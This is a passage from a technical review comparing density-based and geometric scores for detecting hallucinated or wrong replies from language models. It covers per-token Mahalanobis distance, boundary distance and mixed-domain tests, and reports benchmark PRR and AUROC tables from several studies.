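They first tried the plain, relative and robust density scores on a single averaged embedding per text. On most datasets the PRR was close to zero or negative, no better than random discarding. GSM8K was the exception, but sequence probability did at least as well there. Using embeddings from earlier layers did not help.

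Their first change was to compute a Mahalanobis distance for every token in the reply and then average the distances, instead of averaging the hidden states first. The order matters because the distance is squared. If both versions use the same mean and covariance, then

average distance of the tokens = distance of the average token + spread of the tokens around their own average

For example, suppose hidden states had one entry, with a reference mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One four-token reply has the values 1, 1, 1 and 1, and another has 0, 0, 0 and 4. Both average 1, so the original method gives both a distance of 1. Averaging the four distances instead gives 1 for the first reply and 16/4 = 4 for the second. A single odd token, such as a wrong name, therefore has more effect on the score, although that effect is still smaller in a long reply.

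Token distances did better than the original version on every dataset except SAMSum, where all methods performed similarly. They usually worked best in the middle layers.

### A reference sample of correct replies

The second change was to the reference sample. A general-purpose model's training data is enormous and usually private, and the model may handle parts of it badly. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore had the model answer training questions from each dataset and kept only the tokens from good replies. On five datasets, including TriviaQA and GSM8K, a good reply had to match the reference answer exactly. On the others, it had to score above 0.3 on AlignScore, a trained model that rates the consistency between two texts.

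This selection consistently improved the token distances. PRR rose most, by 0.2 to 0.3, on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

An invented example shows why selection can make such a difference. Suppose nine in ten replies are wrong. Along one direction, correct replies are centered at 0 and wrong replies at 5, and both groups have a variance of 1. The next table gives the squared distance of a typical reply of each kind.

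| Reference sample | Mean | Variance | Typical right reply | Typical wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 4.5 | 3.25 | 6.2 | 0.08 |
| Right replies only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

When the sample includes all replies, the correct ones look unusual, which may explain some of the reversed settings in the 46-score study. Removing the wrong replies from the sample corrects the direction of the score.

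Using only correct replies as the reference sample also changes the meaning of the score, because a large distance now means that a reply is unlike the correct ones. A misconception that the model has read thousands of times is familiar, but a reply that repeats it does not enter the sample. Someone therefore has to label replies before the score can be computed. The large gain on TruthfulQA fits this explanation, since many of the benchmark's false answers are familiar.

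Novelty may still contribute indirectly, because the hidden states of a reply also depend on the question. If a model answers most geography questions correctly and most chemistry questions wrongly, the sample will consist mainly of geography, and even a correct reply about chemistry may look distant. That distance could help detect errors, but only because the labels showed that the model was bad at chemistry. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not score the questions separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the questions.

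A distance score can also use the errors themselves as its reference point. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) measures the straight-line distance from a hidden state to the nearest average of hallucinated states. A small distance therefore suggests hallucination, whereas in a novelty score a large distance does.

### Training on the distances

The best layer varies from task to task, so the third change was to train a linear regression on the distances from all layers. The procedure has five steps:

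1. Divide the labeled replies into two parts.
2. Use the good replies in the first part to fit a mean and covariance for every layer.
3. For each reply in the second part, compute the average token distance at every layer, and compress these distances into ten numbers.
4. Fit a regression that predicts low reply quality from the ten numbers.
5. Refit the means and covariances on all the labeled data.

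Using separate parts makes sense because replies used to fit the mean and covariance tend to lie closer to the mean than new replies do.

The regression can give the distance at some layer a negative weight, so that a larger distance there counts as evidence that a reply is right. This removes the need to guess the direction in advance, but the result is a trained error detector that uses distances as inputs.

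Vazhentsev and colleagues also combined the distances with sequence probability in two ways. They added the probability to the regression as another input, and they tested a hybrid rule that mostly ranks replies by probability alone when the trained distance score is low and by a weighted mix of probability and distance score when that score is high. The rule is consistent with Ren and colleagues' finding that perplexity was more reliable on familiar text, although "familiar" here means close to correct replies.

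Most datasets had 2,000 to 5,000 labeled training examples, and TruthfulQA had 408. On most datasets, training on 200 to 500 examples gave results only slightly worse than training on the full set.

### Results on eleven datasets

The table gives the PRR for Llama 3.1 8B. Reply quality is measured by accuracy for GSM8K and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam) and by AlignScore for the rest. "Trained distance" is the regression on relative Mahalanobis distances, and "combined" adds sequence probability to it.

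| Dataset | Task | Sequence probability | Trained distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summarization | −0.128 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| SAMSum | Summarization | 0.218 | 0.282 | 0.408 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Summarization | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 |
| PubMedQA | Medical questions | −0.011 | 0.213 | 0.202 |
| MedQUAD | Medical questions | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| TruthfulQA | Misconceptions | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
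| GSM8K | Math problems | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| CoQA | Reading comprehension | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The trained distance beat sequence probability on six of the eleven datasets, and the combination beat it on eight. This is a large improvement over the original density scores.

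TriviaQA is the closest of these to a pure test of factual recall. The distance was trained on thousands of labeled trivia answers, but its PRR there was 0.394, against 0.687 for sequence probability. Combining the two raised PRR by only 0.015 over probability alone. Results for Gemma were similar, with 0.450 for the distance, 0.772 for the probability and 0.790 for both.

The MMLU result did not hold for Gemma, where sequence probability alone had a PRR of 0.784 and the combination had 0.769.

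The labels do not fully explain the result, since other trained detectors also used them. *SAPLMA*, an earlier method, trains a small neural network directly on hidden states. On Llama, it did worse than the trained distance on eight of the eleven datasets, by the quality measures in the table, but better on TriviaQA, with a PRR of 0.522. Distances from correct replies therefore seem to summarize hidden states well for a simple regression, though they are not the best summary for every task.

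The researchers also tried to find the false claims in longer replies from Mistral 7B. The trained distance had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.716 for a more elaborate measure based on the model's probabilities. The hybrid of the two had an AUROC of 0.750.

The combined methods added 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate a reply, while methods that compare several sampled replies added 315% to 700%.

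### When the training data excludes the task

Vazhentsev and colleagues then left out one dataset at a time, trained the detectors on 400 examples from each of the others, and tested them on the one left out. They report results for five of the datasets. The next table again gives the PRR for Llama, with the same quality measures.

| Dataset left out | Sequence probability | Combined, trained on the same task | Combined, trained on other tasks | Hybrid, trained on other tasks |
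|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 0.218 | 0.408 | 0.314 | 0.229 |
| MedQUAD | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 | 0.283 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 | 0.644 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 | 0.770 |

The combined regression's performance dropped on every dataset except SciQ, and on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA it fell below sequence probability, which needs no training. The hybrid did better, but on the first three datasets it was almost the same as sequence probability, so the distance contributed very little there.

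The MMLU result is the best evidence that the method can transfer. The hybrid reached 0.770 on MMLU with no multiple-choice questions in its training data, while *SAPLMA* fell from 0.481 to −0.097 on the same dataset.

These tasks were new to the detector but not necessarily to the language model, so the experiment does not measure how the model handles novel inputs. It does show that the detector is least reliable on unexpected kinds of text, which is a practical problem because a novelty warning should be most useful there. Vazhentsev and colleagues advise caution when using the detector outside the tasks it was trained on.

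### Distance to a different next token

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, take another approach from image classification. They compare a hallucination to the wrong label a classifier must give an image from a new class. They treat a language model as a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and adapt two methods for detecting unfamiliar images.

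The more successful one measures the distance to a decision boundary. At each step, the model's last layer gives every token a score by multiplying the hidden state by that token's vector of weights and adding a constant, which is zero in some models. The token with the highest score is the model's first choice. The boundary with an alternative token is the set of hidden states at which the two scores would be equal, and its distance is

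distance = (score of first choice − score of alternative) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two tokens' weight vectors, and the denominator is the straight-line distance between them. A small result means a slight change in the hidden state would make the alternative token score higher. Liu and colleagues average this result over many alternatives, adjust for the length of the hidden state, and average again over the tokens in the reply.

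The numerator already measures confidence. A model converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum, so the difference between two scores equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the weight vectors are 2 units apart. If the first choice has a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.3, the distance is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.009, it is ln(100)/2, or about 2.3. The method therefore rescales information that sequence probability and perplexity also use.

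The researchers tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions such as which kind of place would use a revolving door as a security measure. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The table gives the AUROC for two models on 1,221 questions.

| Score | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.619 |
| Closeness to the chosen token's weights | 0.661 | 0.716 |
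| Boundary distance, all alternatives | 0.682 | 0.715 |
| Boundary distance, chosen number of alternatives | 0.692 | 0.725 |

Boundary distance beat perplexity on this test in all nine models that Liu and colleagues tried, including one with 32 billion parameters, where the AUROC was 0.657 against 0.584. For Llama, comparing the first choice with only the runner-up gave an AUROC of 0.686, so most of the gain does not depend on the rest of the vocabulary. The method also beat perplexity on two math problem sets and on TruthfulQA. They note that its advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers are often only a few tokens long.

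In one of their experiments, the score for Llama became more accurate when it stopped using a reference sample of familiar text. Measuring closeness to the chosen token's weights requires an estimate of the average hidden state in training. When the researchers estimated it from CommonsenseQA's training questions, the AUROC was 0.628, slightly below perplexity's. It rose to 0.661 when they replaced the estimate with a point calculated from the model's weights, where the scores of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible. For Llama, that point is zero.

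Distance from a boundary and distance from familiar data can also give conflicting results. Lee and colleagues preferred the Mahalanobis distance because abnormal images can be labeled confidently. A boundary score would rate those images as safe, while a density score would flag them. Liu and colleagues' results support using confidence to detect errors, but don't show whether density would have worked on the same questions.

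### What other geometric scores respond to

A score that rises for hallucinations may be responding to something other than falsehood. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) examined three scores that are based on the arrangement of a model's internal states and use no reference sample. The hidden score measures the volume that the tokens' hidden states span, matrix entropy measures how evenly those states spread across directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

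The researchers wrote simple questions about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how many times a word appears in a list. They paired each question with a correct reply in a fixed format, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and then altered the pair in one of five ways. Llama 3.1 8B read these texts instead of writing its own, so the researchers controlled what was wrong with each reply. The table gives the AUROC for separating the most severe alterations from correct replies, with all three subjects pooled.

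| Alteration | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Reply to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Several contradictory answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Reply cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Hedging, such as "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

All three scores detected irrelevant replies much better than wrong numbers. Two of them almost always rated contradictory replies as safer than correct ones. Repetition may explain this for the hidden score, since repeated sentences could have similar hidden states that add little volume. The hedged replies were still correct, so a score that flags them is detecting tone. These values are also somewhat optimistic because each comes from the best-performing layer.

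Much of the hidden score's poor performance at detecting wrong numbers came from pooling the subjects. Its AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting, but 0.57 on all three together, because typical scores differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. In the news summarizer study, pooling improved the distances because the less familiar collections also had worse summaries. Here the subject did not predict correctness, so the differences between subjects only added noise.

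Yeats and colleagues fixed this by comparing each reply with altered versions of itself. They changed the number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, and scored all six versions. Then they computed

normalized score = (score of the reply − average score of the six versions) / standard deviation of the six scores

A correct reply should score lower than its altered versions, but there is no reason to expect this of a wrong reply. For the smallest errors, this comparison raised the pooled AUROC from about 0.56 to 0.96 for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the attention score.

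Every version contains the same question, so any amount the question adds equally to all seven scores cancels out. The repair works by removing the differences between inputs that a novelty score is meant to measure. The method is easy to apply to numbers, but for ordinary text another model might have to find the part of the reply to check and suggest plausible alternatives. The wrong answers in this test were also changed numbers, which suits the method.

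### When most sampled answers are wrong

Density can also describe how a model's answers to one question cluster. In *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers to each question and embedded them with a separate model. They expected wrong answers to lie in sparse regions, away from the average answer.

They tested this on questions where a model's first answer was wrong and the 20 samples included both right and wrong answers. When at most half of the samples were wrong, the wrong ones tended to be more isolated and farther from the average. When more than three quarters were wrong, the relationship reversed for all six measures they tried. Between those two levels, distance from the average had already reversed, and the evidence for the other measures was weak or inconclusive.

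For example, suppose 16 of 20 answers name Sydney as Australia's capital and four name Canberra, and their embeddings are single numbers, 0 for Sydney and 1 for Canberra. The average is 0.2, so the wrong answers are 0.2 away from it and the right ones 0.8. The five nearest neighbors of each "Sydney" are identical to it, so their average squared distance from it is 0. Each "Canberra" has only three identical neighbors, so two of its five nearest are "Sydney" and the average squared distance is 2/5, or 0.4. Sydney therefore scores better on both measures, and Canberra would if the counts were reversed.

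This limits how much such scores can correct. On questions where the model's samples included both right and wrong answers, Phillips and colleagues replaced its first answer with the sample that looked least suspicious. This lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's hallucination rate by 31 percentage points on a set of real patients' questions. On TriviaQA, it raised the rate for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, by half a percentage point. When that model was wrong, few of its other samples were right.

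The share of wrong samples is unknown in use, so nobody can tell in advance which direction applies. Phillips and colleagues propose first checking how widely the answers spread, since a wide spread suggests that few are reliable. For GPT-4o mini on TriviaQA, their measure of spread detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.767. But if the model gives the same false answer every time, the spread is small and the check misses the error.

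## Why question answering and summarization give different results

Density scores worked fairly well in an early summarization study and poorly in most later tests of question answering. The studies differed in more than the task. The early study tested a specialized model on a mixture of texts, while most question-answering tests gave a general-purpose model one kind of question at a time. When general-purpose models summarize one kind of text, density scores work about as poorly as they do on most questions. The mixture of texts is the best-supported explanation for the early success, and mixing sources can have a similar effect in question answering.

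### Results by task in one benchmark

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared the same scores on question answering, summarization and translation. It used the base versions of Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B v0.2, which have no training in following instructions. For each dataset, it set aside 1,000 examples to fit the density scores. These scores used the average hidden state of the reply, so they measure how unusual the reply is, not how unusual the input is.

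The table lists the PRR for Stable LM first, then Mistral. AlignScore here compares each reply with a reference answer, and COMET is a trained measure of translation quality.

| Dataset | Task | Quality measure | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Closed-book trivia | AlignScore | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.14 / −0.14 | 0.56 / 0.63 |
| CoQA | Questions about a supplied passage | AlignScore | −0.03 / −0.04 | 0.00 / −0.05 | 0.28 / 0.33 |
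| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam | Accuracy | −0.02 / −0.04 | −0.13 / −0.11 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| GSM8K | Math problems | Accuracy | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.35 / 0.47 |
| XSum | Summarization | AlignScore | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.05 | −0.09 / 0.06 |
| XSum | Summarization | ROUGE-L | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.07 | −0.24 / 0.06 |
| WMT14 | French to English | COMET | 0.00 / −0.05 | 0.03 / −0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
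| WMT19 | German to English | COMET | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.45 |

The distances did best on GSM8K, which the benchmark counts as question answering, and did worse than discarding outputs at random on TriviaQA. The performance gap between those two datasets is far larger than the gap between XSum and most of the question sets. Vashurin and colleagues do not explain the GSM8K result, but harder problems may need unusual solutions, in which case distance would partly reflect difficulty.

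How well sequence probability predicted quality varied more between tasks than how well distance did. Sequence probability was a good predictor on TriviaQA and useless on XSum, so for Stable LM the relative distance was the better predictor on summaries, though still a weak one. Vashurin and colleagues point out that a model's probabilities reflect its uncertainty about wording as well as about content, and a summary can be worded in many more ways than a trivia answer. The quality of the XSum summaries could still be predicted to some extent, because a measure of agreement in meaning among sampled replies had a PRR of about 0.3 by AlignScore for both models.

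Results also depended on the choice of density score. For Stable LM's summaries, scored with AlignScore, robust density estimation had a PRR of −0.59 and the relative distance had a PRR of 0.10. A hybrid of Mahalanobis distance and sequence probability had the highest PRR of any score for Stable LM on GSM8K, at 0.50, but its PRR on XSum was −0.29, lower than that of either component.

Even within this benchmark, the tasks are not fully comparable. The trivia, exam and math prompts included five worked examples, while the summarization and translation prompts included none. The quality measures also differed, and the choice of measure can change the result a great deal. On Stable LM's German translations, sequence probability had a PRR of 0.50 when quality was measured with COMET but only 0.11 with AlignScore.

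### One kind of text or several

The best evidence about mixing texts comes from the summarization study by Ren and colleagues. The tau correlation between reply distance and quality was 0.053 among BBC articles and 0.385 across all four collections. Both figures are for summarization, so the task cannot explain the difference.

XSum also consists of BBC articles, and relative distance had a PRR of only 0.05 to 0.11 on it in the later benchmark. PRR and tau are different measures, but in both studies distance was of little use for identifying bad summaries of BBC articles. The results conflict only when one compares the pooled result from the early study with single-dataset results from later ones.

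If mixing texts produced the early success, mixing sources should also make novelty look useful in question answering. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran a test of this kind in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, though without a density score. They trained BERT, a small language model, on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The model answers by selecting a span of text from the passage it is given, so its errors are wrong selections rather than invented statements.

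Each test combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA, NewsQA or Natural Questions. These five collections differ from SQuAD in their style of question and in their passages, which include news articles and web snippets. The model correctly answered 81% of SQuAD questions, but only 48% of TriviaQA questions and 18% of SearchQA questions. Its average across the five collections was 39%.

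With a gap that large, simply knowing where a question came from would be a useful warning. On average, about 76% of the model's wrong answers in such a mixture, but only 32% of its right ones, would be to outside questions. A score that recognized the source perfectly and carried no other information would therefore have an AUROC for errors of

0.5 + (0.76 − 0.32)/2 = 0.72

The score's AUROC would range from 0.68 with TriviaQA as the outside collection to 0.81 with SearchQA, but would be 0.5 within SQuAD alone. Some of the accuracy gap comes from how answers were marked. In one pairing, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 of their system's most confident errors on TriviaQA and found that 62% were acceptable answers that did not exactly match the reference.

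### A detector of outside questions

Kamath and colleagues also compared several ways of deciding which questions to answer. The simplest used the probability of the model's chosen answer. Another trained a small classifier to predict whether the answer was correct from the five highest answer probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. They trained one version of the classifier on SQuAD questions only and another on SQuAD plus one outside collection, which was always different from the test collection.

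In an additional experiment, the same kind of classifier received the same inputs but was trained only to recognize outside questions. The table shows the share of questions each method could answer while keeping accuracy at 80% or 90%. The row for perfect knowledge of the source is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Basis for deciding what to answer | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
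|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Detector of outside questions | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD and an outside collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of the source | about 51% | 0% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The detector did worse than answer probability at both levels. Kamath and colleagues conclude that it cannot identify which outside questions the model would get right, and they call rejecting every outside question too conservative. Guérin and colleagues make the same objection to novelty detection in general.

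That is only part of the explanation, because the detector was also poor at separating the two sources. If it had separated them perfectly, the system could have answered all the SQuAD questions, which made up half of the test, with 81% accuracy. That would have met the 80% target, but only because the target is just below the model's accuracy on SQuAD. Perfect separation would be useless for a 90% target because it does not show which SQuAD answers are wrong.

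The detector used probabilities and lengths rather than embeddings, so the experiment tests rejecting unfamiliar questions but not embedding distance. A density score might have detected the outside questions better.

Information about the source helped more when combined with the model's confidence. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on outside questions. A single probability threshold therefore let through too many outside answers. The error predictor could partly correct for this because passage length differs greatly between collections. Without passage length, the share of questions the model could answer at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%.

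Kamath and colleagues also varied the proportions of questions in the mixture. When all the questions came from SQuAD, or all from an outside collection, the error predictor had almost no advantage over answer probability. It helped most when the test contained both. Ren and colleagues similarly found that adding distance to perplexity didn't help on BBC articles alone, but did help when they pooled the collections.

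### Narrow tuning and broad training

In a mix of familiar and unfamiliar texts, novelty helps predict errors only if the model does worse on the unfamiliar ones, which depends on its training. When Kamath and colleagues added 2,000 SearchQA examples to the training data, accuracy on SearchQA rose from 18% to 60%, while accuracy on SQuAD stayed at about 81%. The SearchQA questions were just as different from SQuAD as before, but knowing a question's source became much less useful for predicting errors, with the AUROC of a perfect source label falling from what would be 0.81 to 0.63.

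The effect was smaller for NewsQA, where the same number of its own examples raised accuracy only from 40% to 44%. Broader training therefore doesn't always close the gap quickly.

The summarizer in the early study was in a similar position to the SQuAD model because it had no comparable training on chats or Reddit stories. A large distance meant that a text was unlike the material the model had learned the task from.

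For a general-purpose model, a large distance from the reference sample is a less useful guide to what the model can do. A chat between friends is far from BBC news, but the model was probably trained on many chats. Similarly, a small translation system trained only on medical text hallucinated often in other domains, while the hallucination rate of a large one trained on varied web text differed only slightly between domains.

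The distances have not worked as well for summarization by general-purpose models as they did in early work. They were of little use on XSum in Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, and Vazhentsev and colleagues found similar results when they tested newer models on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum separately.

The evidence about chat models comes from Agnimo and colleagues. On RAGTruth, their distances tended to be higher for correct replies than for incorrect ones. RAGTruth mixes summaries with other kinds of reply, which may have caused this reversal and could hide a weak association among the summaries.

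None of these studies repeated the early study with a broader model. That would require giving a general-purpose model BBC articles, Reddit stories and chats, measuring distance from BBC articles only, and pooling the results. If the model summarized chats as well as news, distance should lose most of its power to predict summary quality, even in the pooled data.

### Facts in the text or in the model

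Unusual source text may make a model summarize less accurately, whereas a closed-book question about a rarely mentioned fact can look ordinary. A score based on the input might therefore predict hallucination better when the supplied text contains the needed facts.

In the available results, distance does not consistently work better when the model is given source text. On CoQA, where questions come with a passage, the distances had PRRs of −0.05 to 0.00, slightly better than on closed-book trivia but no better than random discarding. On RAGTruth, the relationship reversed even though the source text was supplied, while on the closed-book questions in the same study the distances were close to guessing. Distance did work on GSM8K, where the problems contain all the numbers needed, but solving them also takes several steps of reasoning.

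A model can give wrong answers to familiar-looking questions even when it is given a passage to answer from. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that look very similar to answerable ones but have no answer in the passage. A model trained only on the original SQuAD gets all of them wrong because it always selects some span of the passage. Kamath and colleagues tested whether low confidence could identify these questions. On a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, their error predictor scored 54.0% and answer probability scored 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the more common response.

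These comparisons cover only scores for replies or confidence, so they cannot rule out an advantage specific to input novelty. A cleaner test would put the same questions to the same model with and without the passage. These studies used TriviaQA both ways, with a passage in Kamath and colleagues' tests and without one in the benchmark, but the models and scores also differed.

### One wrong detail or a wholly wrong reply

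Density scores may also depend on how much of the reply is wrong. Suppose one 60-token summary of a report about a factory gets only one token wrong, the year the factory opened, while another of the same length describes a football match. Both summaries are false, but the second would change an averaged embedding much more.

For simplicity, assume that averaged embeddings vary independently in 1,000 directions, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distances of ordinary summaries then have a standard deviation of about 45. Also assume that an error shifts the hidden state of each affected token by 3 units in 50 of those directions.

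| Error | Tokens affected | Shift of the average in each direction | Expected increase in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong year | 1 of 60 | 3/60 = 0.05 | 50 × 0.05² = 0.125 |
| Wholly off topic | 60 of 60 | 3 | 50 × 3² = 450 |

The off-topic summary would stand out by about ten standard deviations, while the wrong year would be undetectable. In a real model the difference would be smaller, because the hidden states of later tokens also reflect the year.

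Several results fit this explanation. In the early study, the reply distance was informative for summaries of Reddit stories and chats, where the model often failed badly, but not for BBC summaries. Vazhentsev and colleagues improved the score on most datasets by measuring each token's distance separately, which reduces the dilution. Yeats and colleagues found that other scores based on hidden states were much better at detecting a reply to a different question than at detecting a wrong number.

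Dilution cannot explain the failure on trivia, however. The reference answers in TriviaQA average about four tokens, so a wrong name can be most of the reply, yet both distances had a PRR of −0.14. This is probably because the names of different cities or people get similar scores. Vashurin and colleagues also grouped replies from all seven datasets by length. The Mahalanobis distance had a PRR of 0.12 for replies of one or two characters, −0.48 for those of 7 to 24 characters, and −0.14 to −0.23 for longer ones. These groups contain different mixtures of tasks, but they show no general advantage for short replies.

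An off-topic reply raises the reply distance only if it is unlike the replies in the reference sample. The medical translator's line about renal impairment had nothing to do with its source sentence, but it might still be close to a reference sample of medical translations.

The type of failure is therefore a plausible reason for some of the contrast, but we cannot tell how much from the overall ratings in the early summarization study.

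### Factors that vary together

The next table compares the studies. A "narrow" model is one that researchers trained or tuned on one main source for the task, and a "broad" model is a general-purpose language model. Because the studies use different outcome measures, only the signs of their results can be compared directly. For the benchmark, the ranges cover the plain and relative distances.

| Study | Task | Texts tested together | Model | Outcome |
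|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Summarization | BBC articles only | Narrow | No clear association (tau 0.015 for input, 0.053 for reply) |
| Ren and colleagues | Summarization | News, Reddit stories and chats | Narrow | Clear association (tau 0.336 for input, 0.385 for reply) |
| Ren and colleagues | Translation | Ten test sets | Narrow | Weak association (tau 0.195 for input, 0.170 for reply) |
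| Kamath and colleagues | Questions with a passage | SQuAD and one outside collection | Narrow | Detector of outside questions worse than answer probability; no density score |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Question answering | One dataset at a time | Broad | PRR −0.14 to 0.00, but 0.29 to 0.39 on GSM8K |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Summarization | BBC articles only | Broad | PRR 0.00 to 0.11 |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Translation | One dataset at a time | Broad | PRR −0.05 to 0.10 |
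| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Summarization and question answering | One dataset at a time | Broad | Mostly near or below zero, except on GSM8K |
| Agnimo and colleagues | Short closed-book questions | One dataset | Broad | Close to guessing |
| Agnimo and colleagues | Summaries, answers and descriptions | Three tasks | Broad | Reversed |

Outside GSM8K, a density score has clearly succeeded only with a narrow model tested on a mixture of texts. Every broad model except those tested on RAGTruth was tested on one dataset at a time, so breadth and mixture almost always changed together. The comparison within the early study shows that mixture mattered for a narrow summarizer, but it cannot show how much mixture would matter for a broad one.

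The early study also measured distance from the model's own tuning data, while the later ones used samples from each test. It used human ratings of overall quality, whereas most later results depend on reference answers or on whether a reply contains an unsupported claim. Only the early study scored inputs separately from replies, so the results for general-purpose models do not directly measure input novelty.

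The table also has no test of a density score on question answering across several domains. Kamath and colleagues' mixtures would suit such a test because the source of each question is known and the gap in accuracy is large. If the test scored both questions and answers, and reported results within each collection as well as for the mixture, it would show whether embedding distance does more than identify the source. Repeating it with a general-purpose model would separate the effect of the mixture from that of narrow training.
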